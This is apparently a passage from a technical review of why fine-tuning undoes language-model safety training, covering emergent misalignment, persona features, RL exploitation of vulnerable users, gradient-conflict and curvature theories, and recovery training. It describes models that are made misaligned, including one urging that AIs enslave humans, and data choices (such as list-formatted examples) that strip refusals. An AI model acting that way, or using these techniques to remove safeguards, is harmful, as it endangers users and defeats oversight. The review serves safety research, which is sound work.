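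Fine-tuning can also bring a chat model closer to its base model while moving it mostly in a new direction. If the base model is at (0, 0) on a map and the chat model is at (4, 0), a fine-tuned model at (2, 3) is about 3.6 from the base, closer than the chat model's 4. But it has moved 3 sideways and only 2 back toward the base. To tell whether fine-tuning has restored the pretrained behaviour, researchers need to compare how the fine-tuned and base models behave.

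Whether returning to pretrained behaviour makes a model less safe also depends on the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on pretraining text that differed in how it covered AI. When answering as an AI assistant, the models chose the misaligned option in 9% to 51% of test scenarios. Post-training slightly raised the rate for the 9% model, so returning to its base behaviour would have made it safer by this measure.

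### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found a failure that makes it easier to distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from a shift to new behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then sometimes behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about this work, Evans describes the model answering a question about humans and AI by saying that AIs should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason.

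Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the bad behaviour comes from the base model and reappears because fine-tuning erodes the model's alignment. He compared the base, chat and insecure-code versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The base and insecure-code versions gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the chat version gave it a much lower one. He also took the difference between the average activations of the chat and base versions as a direction, and measured where the insecure-code version's activations fell along it. They were close to the chat version's in early layers and moved towards the base version's in later layers.

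These measurements suggest that some alignment was lost, but they can't show that nothing else changed. A position along one line leaves out sideways movement, so a model at (2, 3) on the map above would appear to be exactly halfway back to the base. Two models can also assign the same probability to a harmful sentence and still differ in how often they write harmful sentences.

The insecure-code model's refusals are evidence against a full return to pretrained behaviour. The model recommended enslaving humanity, but Evans reports that it still refused most harmful requests, unlike a comparison model that the team had fine-tuned to accept them. The base models that Qi and colleagues tested answered most harmful requests, so a model reverting to its base behaviour should presumably lose its refusals early.

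Base models provide the best control, because they have no safety training to lose. Betley's team fine-tuned some on the same insecure code and found that they became misaligned too. The base models tended to answer everything with code, so the team had to put the test questions in a format like that of the training examples. This format made every model more misaligned, but the base models were more misaligned than the chat models when both were tested with it. The base models trained on insecure code also diverged early in training from those trained on secure code. Narrow fine-tuning moved these models away from their pretrained behaviour, so it must do more than remove alignment.

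OpenAI ran a similar control with a version of GPT-4o that had been post-trained but never trained to refuse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned this version and the ordinary one on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. Both became broadly misaligned to about the same degree. Before this fine-tuning, the version without safety training had given misaligned answers to only 7% of the test questions, in a few narrow areas.

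A fine-tuned model may keep traces of its base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misaligned models' alignment scores usually differed from the pretrained model's in both average and spread, though the two sets of scores showed some signs of correlation. The pretrained model's activations could also help predict which questions a misaligned model would answer badly.

### Old characters in new proportions

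The bad behaviour does seem to draw on what the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data, to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that corresponded to misaligned personas. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

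Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. After training on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after harmless training in the same fields. Fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time.

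Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the training examples evidently matters as well as their subject.

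Evans suggests why narrow training could bring out a general character. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so each example makes the malicious character a little more probable, and nothing in the data makes it less probable. As a simplified calculation, suppose the odds of the malicious character are 1 to 100 in a base model and 1 to 10,000 in a chat model, and that each example doubles them. The malicious character becomes more likely than not after 7 examples in the base model and 14 in the chat model. Real fine-tuning is slower and less complete. But after thousands of examples, the difference in starting odds would hardly matter, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that safety training made little difference to the result.

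On this account, the fine-tuned model differs from both the base model and the safety-trained model. A base model can continue text in the voice of a villain, a nurse or a tax adviser, depending on what comes before. Further fine-tuning makes the villain, a character learned in pretraining, more prominent, so the model writes in that voice even when the prompt doesn't call for it.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion weights, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. Vetter and colleagues produced it in all of their much smaller models, so the training data and the counting method probably matter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the usual practice of reporting one misalignment rate, because the rate depends on the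 judge, the threshold and the questions. These doubts apply more to the size of the effect than to the comparison with base models, since Betley's team tested base and chat models in the same way.

### Effects that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues completely suppressed this kind of misalignment with 200 harmless examples, which might suggest that fine-tuning of any sort leaves little behind. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced it partly to superficial properties of the training data. After the researchers evened out these properties, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

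Further fine-tuning can leave almost none of an old behaviour visible on a test without erasing what the model learned before. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1% of the time. But when a system prompt about coding made the situation resemble the insecure-code training, it again gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

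Safety training might leave a similar hidden effect, and reinforcement learning is a good way to look for one. Supervised fine-tuning can push a model towards replies it would never have written, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning trains it only on replies it writes itself. If the model never produces a harmful reply, there is none to reward.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model talked to simulated users, and another language model scored the replies as those users would. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high scores for encouragement to do something harmful or for agreement with their politics. The others preferred careful or balanced answers. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones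 more likely.

A run included 3,000 replies to 600 prompts, with about 1,500 of the replies going to gameable users. A model that starts out encouraging harm in 20% of its replies to these users would produce about 300 harmful replies to learn from, if training didn't change that rate. At a rate of 0.01%, the expected number is 0.15, so the model would probably never produce a harmful reply for training to reward. Both models could have learned the same bad behaviour from supervised examples.

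Results from base models supported this explanation. In the therapy chatbot setting, one of the three, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Both learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so very little. The difference could come from any part of post-training, because the chat models had learned much besides safety. Wang and colleagues better isolated the effect of safety training. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than versions with ordinary safety training. Safety training made no such difference under supervised fine-tuning.

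So safety training can affect what a model learns later. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a chat model is a base model with a removable surface, at least when later training depends on the model's own replies. It is less clear whether this effect protects users. Across the 11 chat models, larger ones exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when they acted as a general advice chatbot (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72).

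Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the reversal to cues in the prompt. When they told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. When they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style, the result was close to that in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to use both kinds of cue better, becoming more careful when a prompt states that a user is vulnerable and more exploitative when a user's tone reveals a wish for approval. The researchers did not train base models in the other two settings, so it is unknown whether safety training reduced exploitation there.

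The researchers also could not predict which models would resist the training. In the therapy setting, the Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights all started with no measurable tendency to exploit gameable users. The 4-billion model stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and finished worse than the two smallest models.

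## Why can harmless fine-tuning remove refusals after a hundred examples?

Fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary instructions and answers can remove most of a model's refusals, even though nothing in them rewards harm. Elasticity, the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, doesn't fully explain this, because Llama lost safety while its outputs were still much closer to the chat model's than to the base model's. Three other explanations concern what fine-tuning does to the weights. The loss of refusals may come from particular examples that weaken safety, from the curvature of the path that training follows, or from a fragile connection near the model's output.

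### Examples that push against safety

Each training example moves the weights in a direction that makes its own answer more likely. The same movement changes the probability of every other answer, including harmful ones. If *g* is the gradient for a harmless example and *h* is the gradient for a harmful answer, one small training step on the harmless example lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about

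(learning rate) × (*g* · *h*)

Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g* = (3, 1) and *h* = (1, 2). Their dot product is 5, so training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. If *g* were (3, −2), the dot product would be −1 and the harmful answer would become slightly less likely. According to the gradient-conflict account, a minority of harmless examples have a large positive dot product and cause most of the loss of refusals.

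He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless examples by a score based on this product and fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on sets of 100. The highest-ranked examples from Alpaca raised the attack success rate from zero to 66.5%, about as much as 100 openly harmful examples did (65.8%). Random Alpaca examples raised it to 13.0%, and the lowest-ranked raised it to 3.8%.

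Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or mathematics. When the researchers reformatted the answers to random examples as lists without changing the content, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that lists may shift the opening words of a reply away from a refusal.

The gradients fit the account less well. Gradients from random examples had a slightly negative cosine similarity to those from harmful ones, about −0.04, so a first training step on them should have made the model a little safer. Training on them still raised the attack success rate to 13.0%. Lists had a similarity of 0.05 and school mathematics only 0.01, but training on random samples of each led to similar attack success rates (39.4% and 41.0%). A gradient measured before training evidently predicts only part of the effect of many training steps.

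To work, the ranking had to reward similarity to harmful answers and also penalise similarity to safe answers to the same requests. When He and colleagues used only similarity to harmful answers, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked, at 53.1% against 46.6%.

The main evidence against gradient conflict as the cause comes from Guo and colleagues. If a few unusual examples caused the loss of safety, leaving them out should keep a model safe. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and the attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. When another group's ranking method was used to pick the low-conflict examples, the rate was 66.7%, and in one version of the model these examples did more damage than random ones. The researchers report that high-conflict examples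 did comparable damage, but they give no figures. They conclude that conflict affects how much safety a model loses but is not necessary for the loss.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weaker than it looks. As they describe it, their first ranking used only similarity to harmful answers, which had already failed in the original study. Their 52.7% is close to the 53.1% found there. The two-sided ranking might have picked out safer examples, but it was not reliable either. On Dolly, its lowest-ranked examples led to an attack success rate of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random ones.

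Other evidence suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four tasks in turn and averaged the attack success rate over the stages. The average was 31.1% with a random fifth of the data, 10.2% with examples that had mid-sized gradients, and 8.4% with those that had the smallest gradients. Limiting the size of every update while using all the data helped only a little, lowering the rate from 36.7% to 31.2%. They also checked whether large gradients pointed back towards the base model's weights, and found a weak tendency to do so in the last layer and none in the middle of the network.

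### How curvature could bend training towards harm

Springer and colleagues start from the opposite puzzle of why ordinary examples do any damage at all. If only a few of the directions in which a model's billions of weights can change affect safety, training on an unrelated task should barely move the weights along them. For example, if 1,000 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights, a change in a random direction would have about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

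They measure sensitivity with Fisher information, which shows how strongly small changes in the weights change the model's output probabilities. Let θ* be the weights of the safety-trained model and Δ a small change to them. The loss of safety, measured as the KL divergence between the old and new replies to safety-related prompts, is approximately

loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along them. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another 0.01, the same step costs 10,000 times as much safety along the first as along the second.

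The theory requires three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means a few directions have large eigenvalues and the rest have eigenvalues close to zero. Initial orthogonality means the first fine-tuning step is nearly at right angles to those few directions, so it looks safe. Curvature coupling means the fine-tuning gradient turns towards them as training proceeds.

A case with two weights shows how the turning works. Let *x* be a harmless direction and *y* a sensitive one, and suppose the fine-tuning loss is −*x* − *xy*. At the starting point, where *x* and *y* are both zero, the loss falls only in the *x* direction, so training begins by increasing *x* and leaves *y* alone. But once *x* is above zero, increasing *y* also lowers the loss. Training follows the new slope, and after a short time *t* the weights have moved to about

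*x* = *t*,  *y* = *t*²/2

If the curvature of the safety loss along *y* is 8, the loss is ½ × 8 × *y*², which equals *t*⁴. Doubling *t* from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the loss by 16, from 0.0001 to 0.0016. The fine-tuning task had nothing to do with safety, and a check of the first step would have found no problem.

The general argument has the same two parts. If *g* is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H is the matrix of its rates of change, the weights move by

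θ(*t*) − θ* = −*t* *g* + (*t*²/2) H*g* + smaller terms

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, by the second condition. The second term is like acceleration, and the third condition says that its part in those directions, weighted by their curvature, is at least γ. The weighted drift is therefore at least about γ*t*²/2. Since the loss is half the square of this drift, it is at least about

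½ (γ*t*²/2)² = γ²*t*⁴/8

and doubling *t* multiplies this bound by 16. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling either one has the same effect.

The proof makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that the starting model gives exactly the ideal replies, though Springer and colleagues show that a weaker condition on the shape of the loss is enough. It also assumes that training follows the gradient smoothly in tiny steps, whereas common optimisers rescale the gradient for each weight. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the proof holds only if the coupling outweighs the effect of the rotation.

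The proof as printed also has a gap. Its approximation of the safety loss leaves out terms that can be as large as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. At *t* = 0.1, the bound could be 0.0001 minus an error of up to 0.001, which guarantees nothing. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. Proving the fourth-power law for a real network would also require showing that the error is smaller along the path that training takes.

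Even if the law holds, it is a lower bound and applies only early in training. If the first fine-tuning step already overlaps with the sensitive directions, the drift grows in proportion to *t* and the loss in proportion to *t*², which is faster at the start. Such overlap seems likely, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions with the strongest effect on harmfulness also strongly affected mathematics, so a mathematics gradient may well not start at right angles to them.

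### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition by estimating Fisher information from 100 safe replies. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But there were 4,096 eigenvalues for each weight matrix, and at most 100 of them could be above zero because the estimate used only 100 gradients, so a steep drop was partly guaranteed. Comparing these eigenvalues with those for another ability would have been more informative.

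They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each by applying the quadratic formula above to the resulting weight changes. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 after training all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
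| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca examples ranked most damaging | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The bad financial advice had high overlap scores, like the openly harmful data, while the summaries, random examples and mathematics had low ones. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had ranked most damaging were an exception. They made both models much more harmful, but their overlap scores did not clearly differ from those of the other harmless datasets. The theory most needs to explain this case, because damage from harmless data is more surprising than damage from bad financial advice. The researchers suggest that noise in their estimate or the variety of the Alpaca examples may be responsible.

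With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. LoRA training on summaries or mathematics left the Llama model about as safe as before, with a harmfulness score of 1.10.

The experiments also don't test the most distinctive part of the theory. The overlap score is computed from the finished weight changes, so it can't distinguish whether curvature turned training in a harmful direction or training headed that way from the first step. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the coupling γ, which they consider too computationally demanding for models of this size, and they didn't track how safety declined over time.

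In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and tracked how far the weights moved in a "danger direction", which they had obtained by training the same model on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first, from 0 to about 6, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.

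This fits the curvature theory's account of a late collapse better than its account of how drift grows. If the loss is quadratic in the drift and a drift of 6 causes a loss of one point, a drift of 12 causes a loss of four, so we would expect a late collapse. But if drift were proportional to *t*², only a quarter of the movement would happen in the first half of training, whereas the measured drift was fast at first and then slowed. The test is indirect, because the danger direction need not be one of the directions with the highest Fisher information, and the researchers used LoRA. They also found almost no movement along a direction obtained from safety training, so fine-tuning had not simply reversed the effect of that training.

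A sudden collapse can also happen without a fourth-power law. Huang and colleagues derive a formula for how fine-tuning changes the share of replies that are safe. One factor is the probability of a safe reply multiplied by the probability of an unsafe one. This product is about 0.001 for a model that is safe 99.9% of the time and 0.25 for a model that is safe half the time, so the same change in logits affects the share of safe replies about 250 times as much in the second model.

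For example, suppose training lowers the log-odds of a safe reply at a constant rate, from 7 to 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3. The share of unsafe replies is then 0.1%, 0.7%, 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. On a test, the model would seem stable and then collapse, even though the log-odds fell at a constant rate. Measuring log-odds as well as attack success rates during fine-tuning would help separate this effect from real acceleration.

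### A broken connection near the output

Guo and colleagues argue that models learn to recognize harm during pretraining, that safety training mainly connects this recognition to refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning breaks the connection.

The experiments compared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: the released chat model and versions given further safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the versions with extra safety training gave no harmful answers on the test. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rates for the three versions were 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% respectively for Llama, and 63.6%, 72.4% and 67.5% for Qwen. Results with Dolly were similar. For a version of Llama trained with DPO, the rate rose from zero to 67.0%, and using 5,000 fine-tuning examples instead of 100 raised it only to 67.9%.

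The models' ability to answer science questions declined less than their tendency to refuse. The researchers fine-tuned the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on the 100 Alpaca examples. The second step lowered Llama's accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. But answering science questions isn't closely comparable to refusal, which was added in post-training. Llama already had the science skill, scoring 92.6% before any training on SciQ.

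To find where the damage occurred, they estimated Fisher information for each layer, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on science questions paired with correct answers. They call the largest eigenvalue of each Fisher matrix its sharpness. Extra safety training reduced sharpness on the harmful requests about a hundredfold through most of the network. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, this sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, but it rose by a factor of 11.2 in one of the final layer's weight matrices. Sharpness on the science questions rose by a factor of 1.2 in the same matrix.

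The researchers then used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final projection to the activations of an earlier layer to show roughly what word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the safe model, refusing words overtook complying words in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, refusing words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but complying words started gaining earlier and gained more. The researchers conclude that the refusal signal remains after fine-tuning, but a stronger compliance signal overrides it.

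This fits the routing account, but the finding needs a comparison with harmless requests. Words such as "sorry" might gain strength in the late layers for any request, perhaps because the scores of all common opening words increase there. If so, the rise would not show whether the model had recognised harm. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence. In models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, they found a harm signal that separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

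The activation patching described earlier is also weak evidence about where in the network fine-tuning did its damage. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations restored almost all of the fine-tuned model's lost margin between refusing and complying words, and copying in the opposite direction made the safe model favour complying words. But only a rescaling step and the final projection come between the final layer and the model's output, so copying these activations is close to copying the output itself. It would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage was.

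The results of patching earlier layers are more informative. These patches had less effect, which suggests that later layers in the fine-tuned model turned a safe-looking state back into compliance. Another possible explanation is that later layers drew on the fine-tuned model's own activations for the words of the request, since the patches replaced activations at only one position. Swapping the late layers' weights between the two models, as Laubrock did in the study of authorship, would test more directly whether the important changes are in those layers.

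### Quick recovery

If harmless fine-tuning removes refusals by breaking routing, the damage should be easy to repair. Indeed, ten safety examples were enough to undo the damage from 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on tests of general abilities mostly changed by a few percentage points during the repair, although one version of Llama lost about 11 points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

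Starting each reply with a short refusal phrase also helped, without any change to the weights. It lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

The argument fails because a refusal phrase had the same effect on the base models Qi and colleagues tested, which had no safety training. A model can continue a refusal without having judged the request.

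Recovery from ten examples is stronger evidence, but the experiment has two weaknesses. It did not test whether the model also refused harmless requests that look harmful, a problem that very small safety datasets can cause. It also did not include a comparison with a model that was never safe. If ten examples could teach a base model to refuse just as well, quick recovery would show only that refusal is easy to learn.

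Huang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison with the experiment described earlier, in which models with more past safety training became safe again faster. They call this rehearsal priming and also found it in emergent misalignment and film reviews, so it may be a general effect of retraining. They propose that earlier training changes which words the model favours within its safe and unsafe replies, even when the overall share of safe replies has returned to its old level. Later training can build on these word preferences, which need not reflect an intact ability to recognise harm.

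### Two remedies that fade

If a sharp region near the output is the problem, training methods that limit movement there or favour flatter regions should protect refusal. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). ASAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss on the training data, so that small changes do little harm. The table gives attack success rates for the versions with 10,000 extra safety examples. These rates all started at zero.

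| Model | Training method | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| | ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| | LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| | ASAM | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| | LoRA | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Both methods helped, LoRA more so, but both protected less as the data grew. For the released Llama chat model, the rate with LoRA rose from 2.4% to 44.8%. The researchers distinguish an early collapse caused by sharpness near the output from a slower erosion as small changes accumulate.

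However, the methods differed in learning rate or number of examples per step as well as in sharpness. After 100 examples, LoRA had also barely changed the Llama model's general knowledge score, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it by 16 percentage points. LoRA may therefore have protected refusal simply by changing the model less. Guo and colleagues don't report how well each method learned the Alpaca task, so we can't tell from the table which one preserves the most safety for the same amount of learning.

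In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning studies should choose their settings by how well the model learns a task. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end of training, when accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they were before fine-tuning.

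They also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automated judge wrongly rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. This error is unlikely to explain the results with Alpaca, whose examples have ordinary written answers, but it is a reason to check any rise in attack success after narrow training.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter as much as any property of the safety-trained model. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, starting training gradually prevented most of the damage from a harmless dataset. *DataRx* (2026) found that lower learning rates generally made models less accurate on their new task, and that Mistral lost a lot of safety even at a low rate. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually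 run such experiments once with one fixed setting and have rarely explored the learning rate or the optimiser. The figures for 100 examples therefore show that harmless data can make refusals collapse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Is the safety-trained model sharp or flat?

According to the curvature theory, fine-tuning does damage because the safety-trained model sits in a region with a few sharply curved directions. Guo and colleagues report that safety training made the model about a hundred times flatter, and that after fine-tuning, sharpness returned only in the last layers. These claims mostly concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

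The theory depends on relative rather than absolute curvature, because it needs a few eigenvalues to be much larger than the others. If safety training changed eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, curvature would fall by a factor of 100, but sensitivity would be just as concentrated. Guo and colleagues did find concentration in their baseline model, apparently the released chat version. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the total of the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for science questions. By another count, 8 directions stood out for safety and 11 for science. This is better evidence for low-rank sensitivity than the original test because it includes a comparison, though the difference between safety and science is not enormous.

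The absolute size of the curvature still matters in the theory because the bound is proportional to it. All else equal, if curvature fell a hundredfold, reaching the same loss would take about 3.2 times as long, because the bound grows with the fourth power of training time (3.2⁴ ≈ 100). Extra safety training should therefore delay the collapse but not prevent it. Results after fine-tuning on 100 examples are mixed. Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples was safer than the released model, but Qwen was slightly less safe.

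The two papers also use different replies. In the theory, Fisher information averages over replies the model itself would give, while Guo and colleagues calculated gradients for fixed refusals. Their measure of sharpness therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts those refusals, because it grows with the square of the gradient, and the gradient on a target word's logit is again *p* − 1, where *p* is the word's probability.

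Suppose that safety training raises the probability of a refusing word from 0.9 to 0.99. The squared gradient falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, because the model predicts the word better. If the probability then dropped to about 0.967, the squared gradient would rise about 11 times. If there are only two possible words and the squared gradient is averaged over the model's own replies, the average is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls only about ninefold when the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

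So the two most striking figures, the hundredfold flattening and the 11.2-fold sharpening, could largely reflect the model learning to refuse and then partly unlearning it. The measurement used requests from the same dataset as the extra safety training, which makes a close fit to the refusals even more likely. The smaller loss of accuracy on science questions would explain their smaller rise. But fit can't explain everything, because a worse fit would tend to raise the gradients throughout the network, and sharpness in the middle layers continued to fall. The contrast between layers is therefore more informative than the size of the increase.

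Springer and colleagues also used fixed safe replies in their experiment, so neither paper measured quite what the theory describes. In the theory, curvature that exists before fine-tuning causes what follows, but the sharpening appeared in a model that had already lost many of its refusals, so it could be a result of the collapse. Measuring both versions of Fisher information every few steps, on requests the model had not trained on, would show whether sharpness rises before refusals disappear or only as they disappear.

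### Superficial, or only exposed?

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety works partly through a shallow mechanism near the output. This could mean that safety training added only a thin connection to abilities the model already had, or that safety involves a lot of computation but fine-tuning easily disturbs the last part of it.

Evidence that the late layers control refusals doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because every behaviour has to pass through the late layers to affect a model's words. If the final-layer activations from a model solving a mathematics problem were copied into another model, the second model would begin its answer in the same way, even if the solution had taken the whole first network to compute. Likewise, a fault near the output can block the effect of either a simple mechanism or an elaborate one.

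The surviving harm signal doesn't distinguish between them either, because much of it seems to come from pretraining. The fairest test would compare a base model with a chat model that harmless fine-tuning had made equally unsafe. Researchers could match the two on the log-odds of refusal, give both the same few safety examples, and test them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful. If both learned to tell the two kinds of request apart equally fast, that would suggest safety training had added little beyond the connection that the harmless fine-tuning broke.

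## Do deeper forms of safety training last longer?

If safety training is easy to undo because it is shallow in some respect, then making it deeper in that respect should make it harder to undo. Several groups have tried to deepen safety training by training refusal further into the reply, changing how the network connects harm to refusal, or moving safety training into pretraining. Nearly all of them checked whether their models resisted altered prompts or replies. Fewer measured how much safety was left after fine-tuning, which is the test of durability.

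### Recovering from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues increased token depth with the 256 training examples mentioned earlier, which they call safety recovery examples. Each has a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. Training lowers

−log p(*r* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ)

which makes the refusal more likely even though the harmful answer has begun. In half the cases *k* was zero, as in ordinary refusal training, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers applied this to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, so that the rest of its behaviour would stay the same.

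The training did increase token depth. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions in harmful answers, and the rate of harmful replies after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also became more resistant to attacks it had not trained on, with the success rate falling from 54.9% to 11.3% for unusual sampling settings and from 36.5% to 18.4% for prompts with automatically optimised text added. Its answers to ordinary instructions were only slightly worse, beating those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training.

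Extra safety training alone does not seem to explain this effect. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model on plain refusals to the same requests, it still continued most of the harmful openings.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original chat model and the recovery-trained one on six datasets. The table gives the attack success rates on direct requests after this fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Original chat model | With recovery training |
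|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Recovery training prevented most of the damage from harmless data, but much less of the damage from harmful data. The researchers' measurements suggest a possible reason. Most of the damage from the summaries and database queries came in the first ten training steps, when the attack success rates reached 22.1% and 13.6%. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only 25.5% and 14.9%. The chat model usually opened harmless answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas these datasets go straight to the answer. Unlearning that habit takes large changes at the opening token positions,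 and the researchers suspect that these changes also disturb refusals.

If harmless fine-tuning mainly weakens refusal at the start of a reply, a model that can recover later may still refuse. If it refuses at the start with probability *a* and, when that fails, recovers with probability *r*, the share of harmful replies is (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). When fine-tuning lowers *a* to 0.6, a model with *r* = 0.4 gives harmful replies 24% of the time, and one with *r* = 0.95 does so 2% of the time. These figures are close to the results for dialogue summaries. Harmful fine-tuning data contain complete harmful answers, so they also train the model not to recover, and the ability to recover should help less.

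This explanation assumes that harmless fine-tuning leaves *r* alone, and an independent test casts doubt on that.

### An independent test of recovery training

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of recovery training, as a comparison for its own method of inserting markers into a reply. The harmful openings were much longer than those in the original experiment. After 500 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained model refused to continue in 58.1% of AdvBench cases, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary chat model. On three other sets of harmful requests, the recovery-trained model refused in 47% to 61% of cases.

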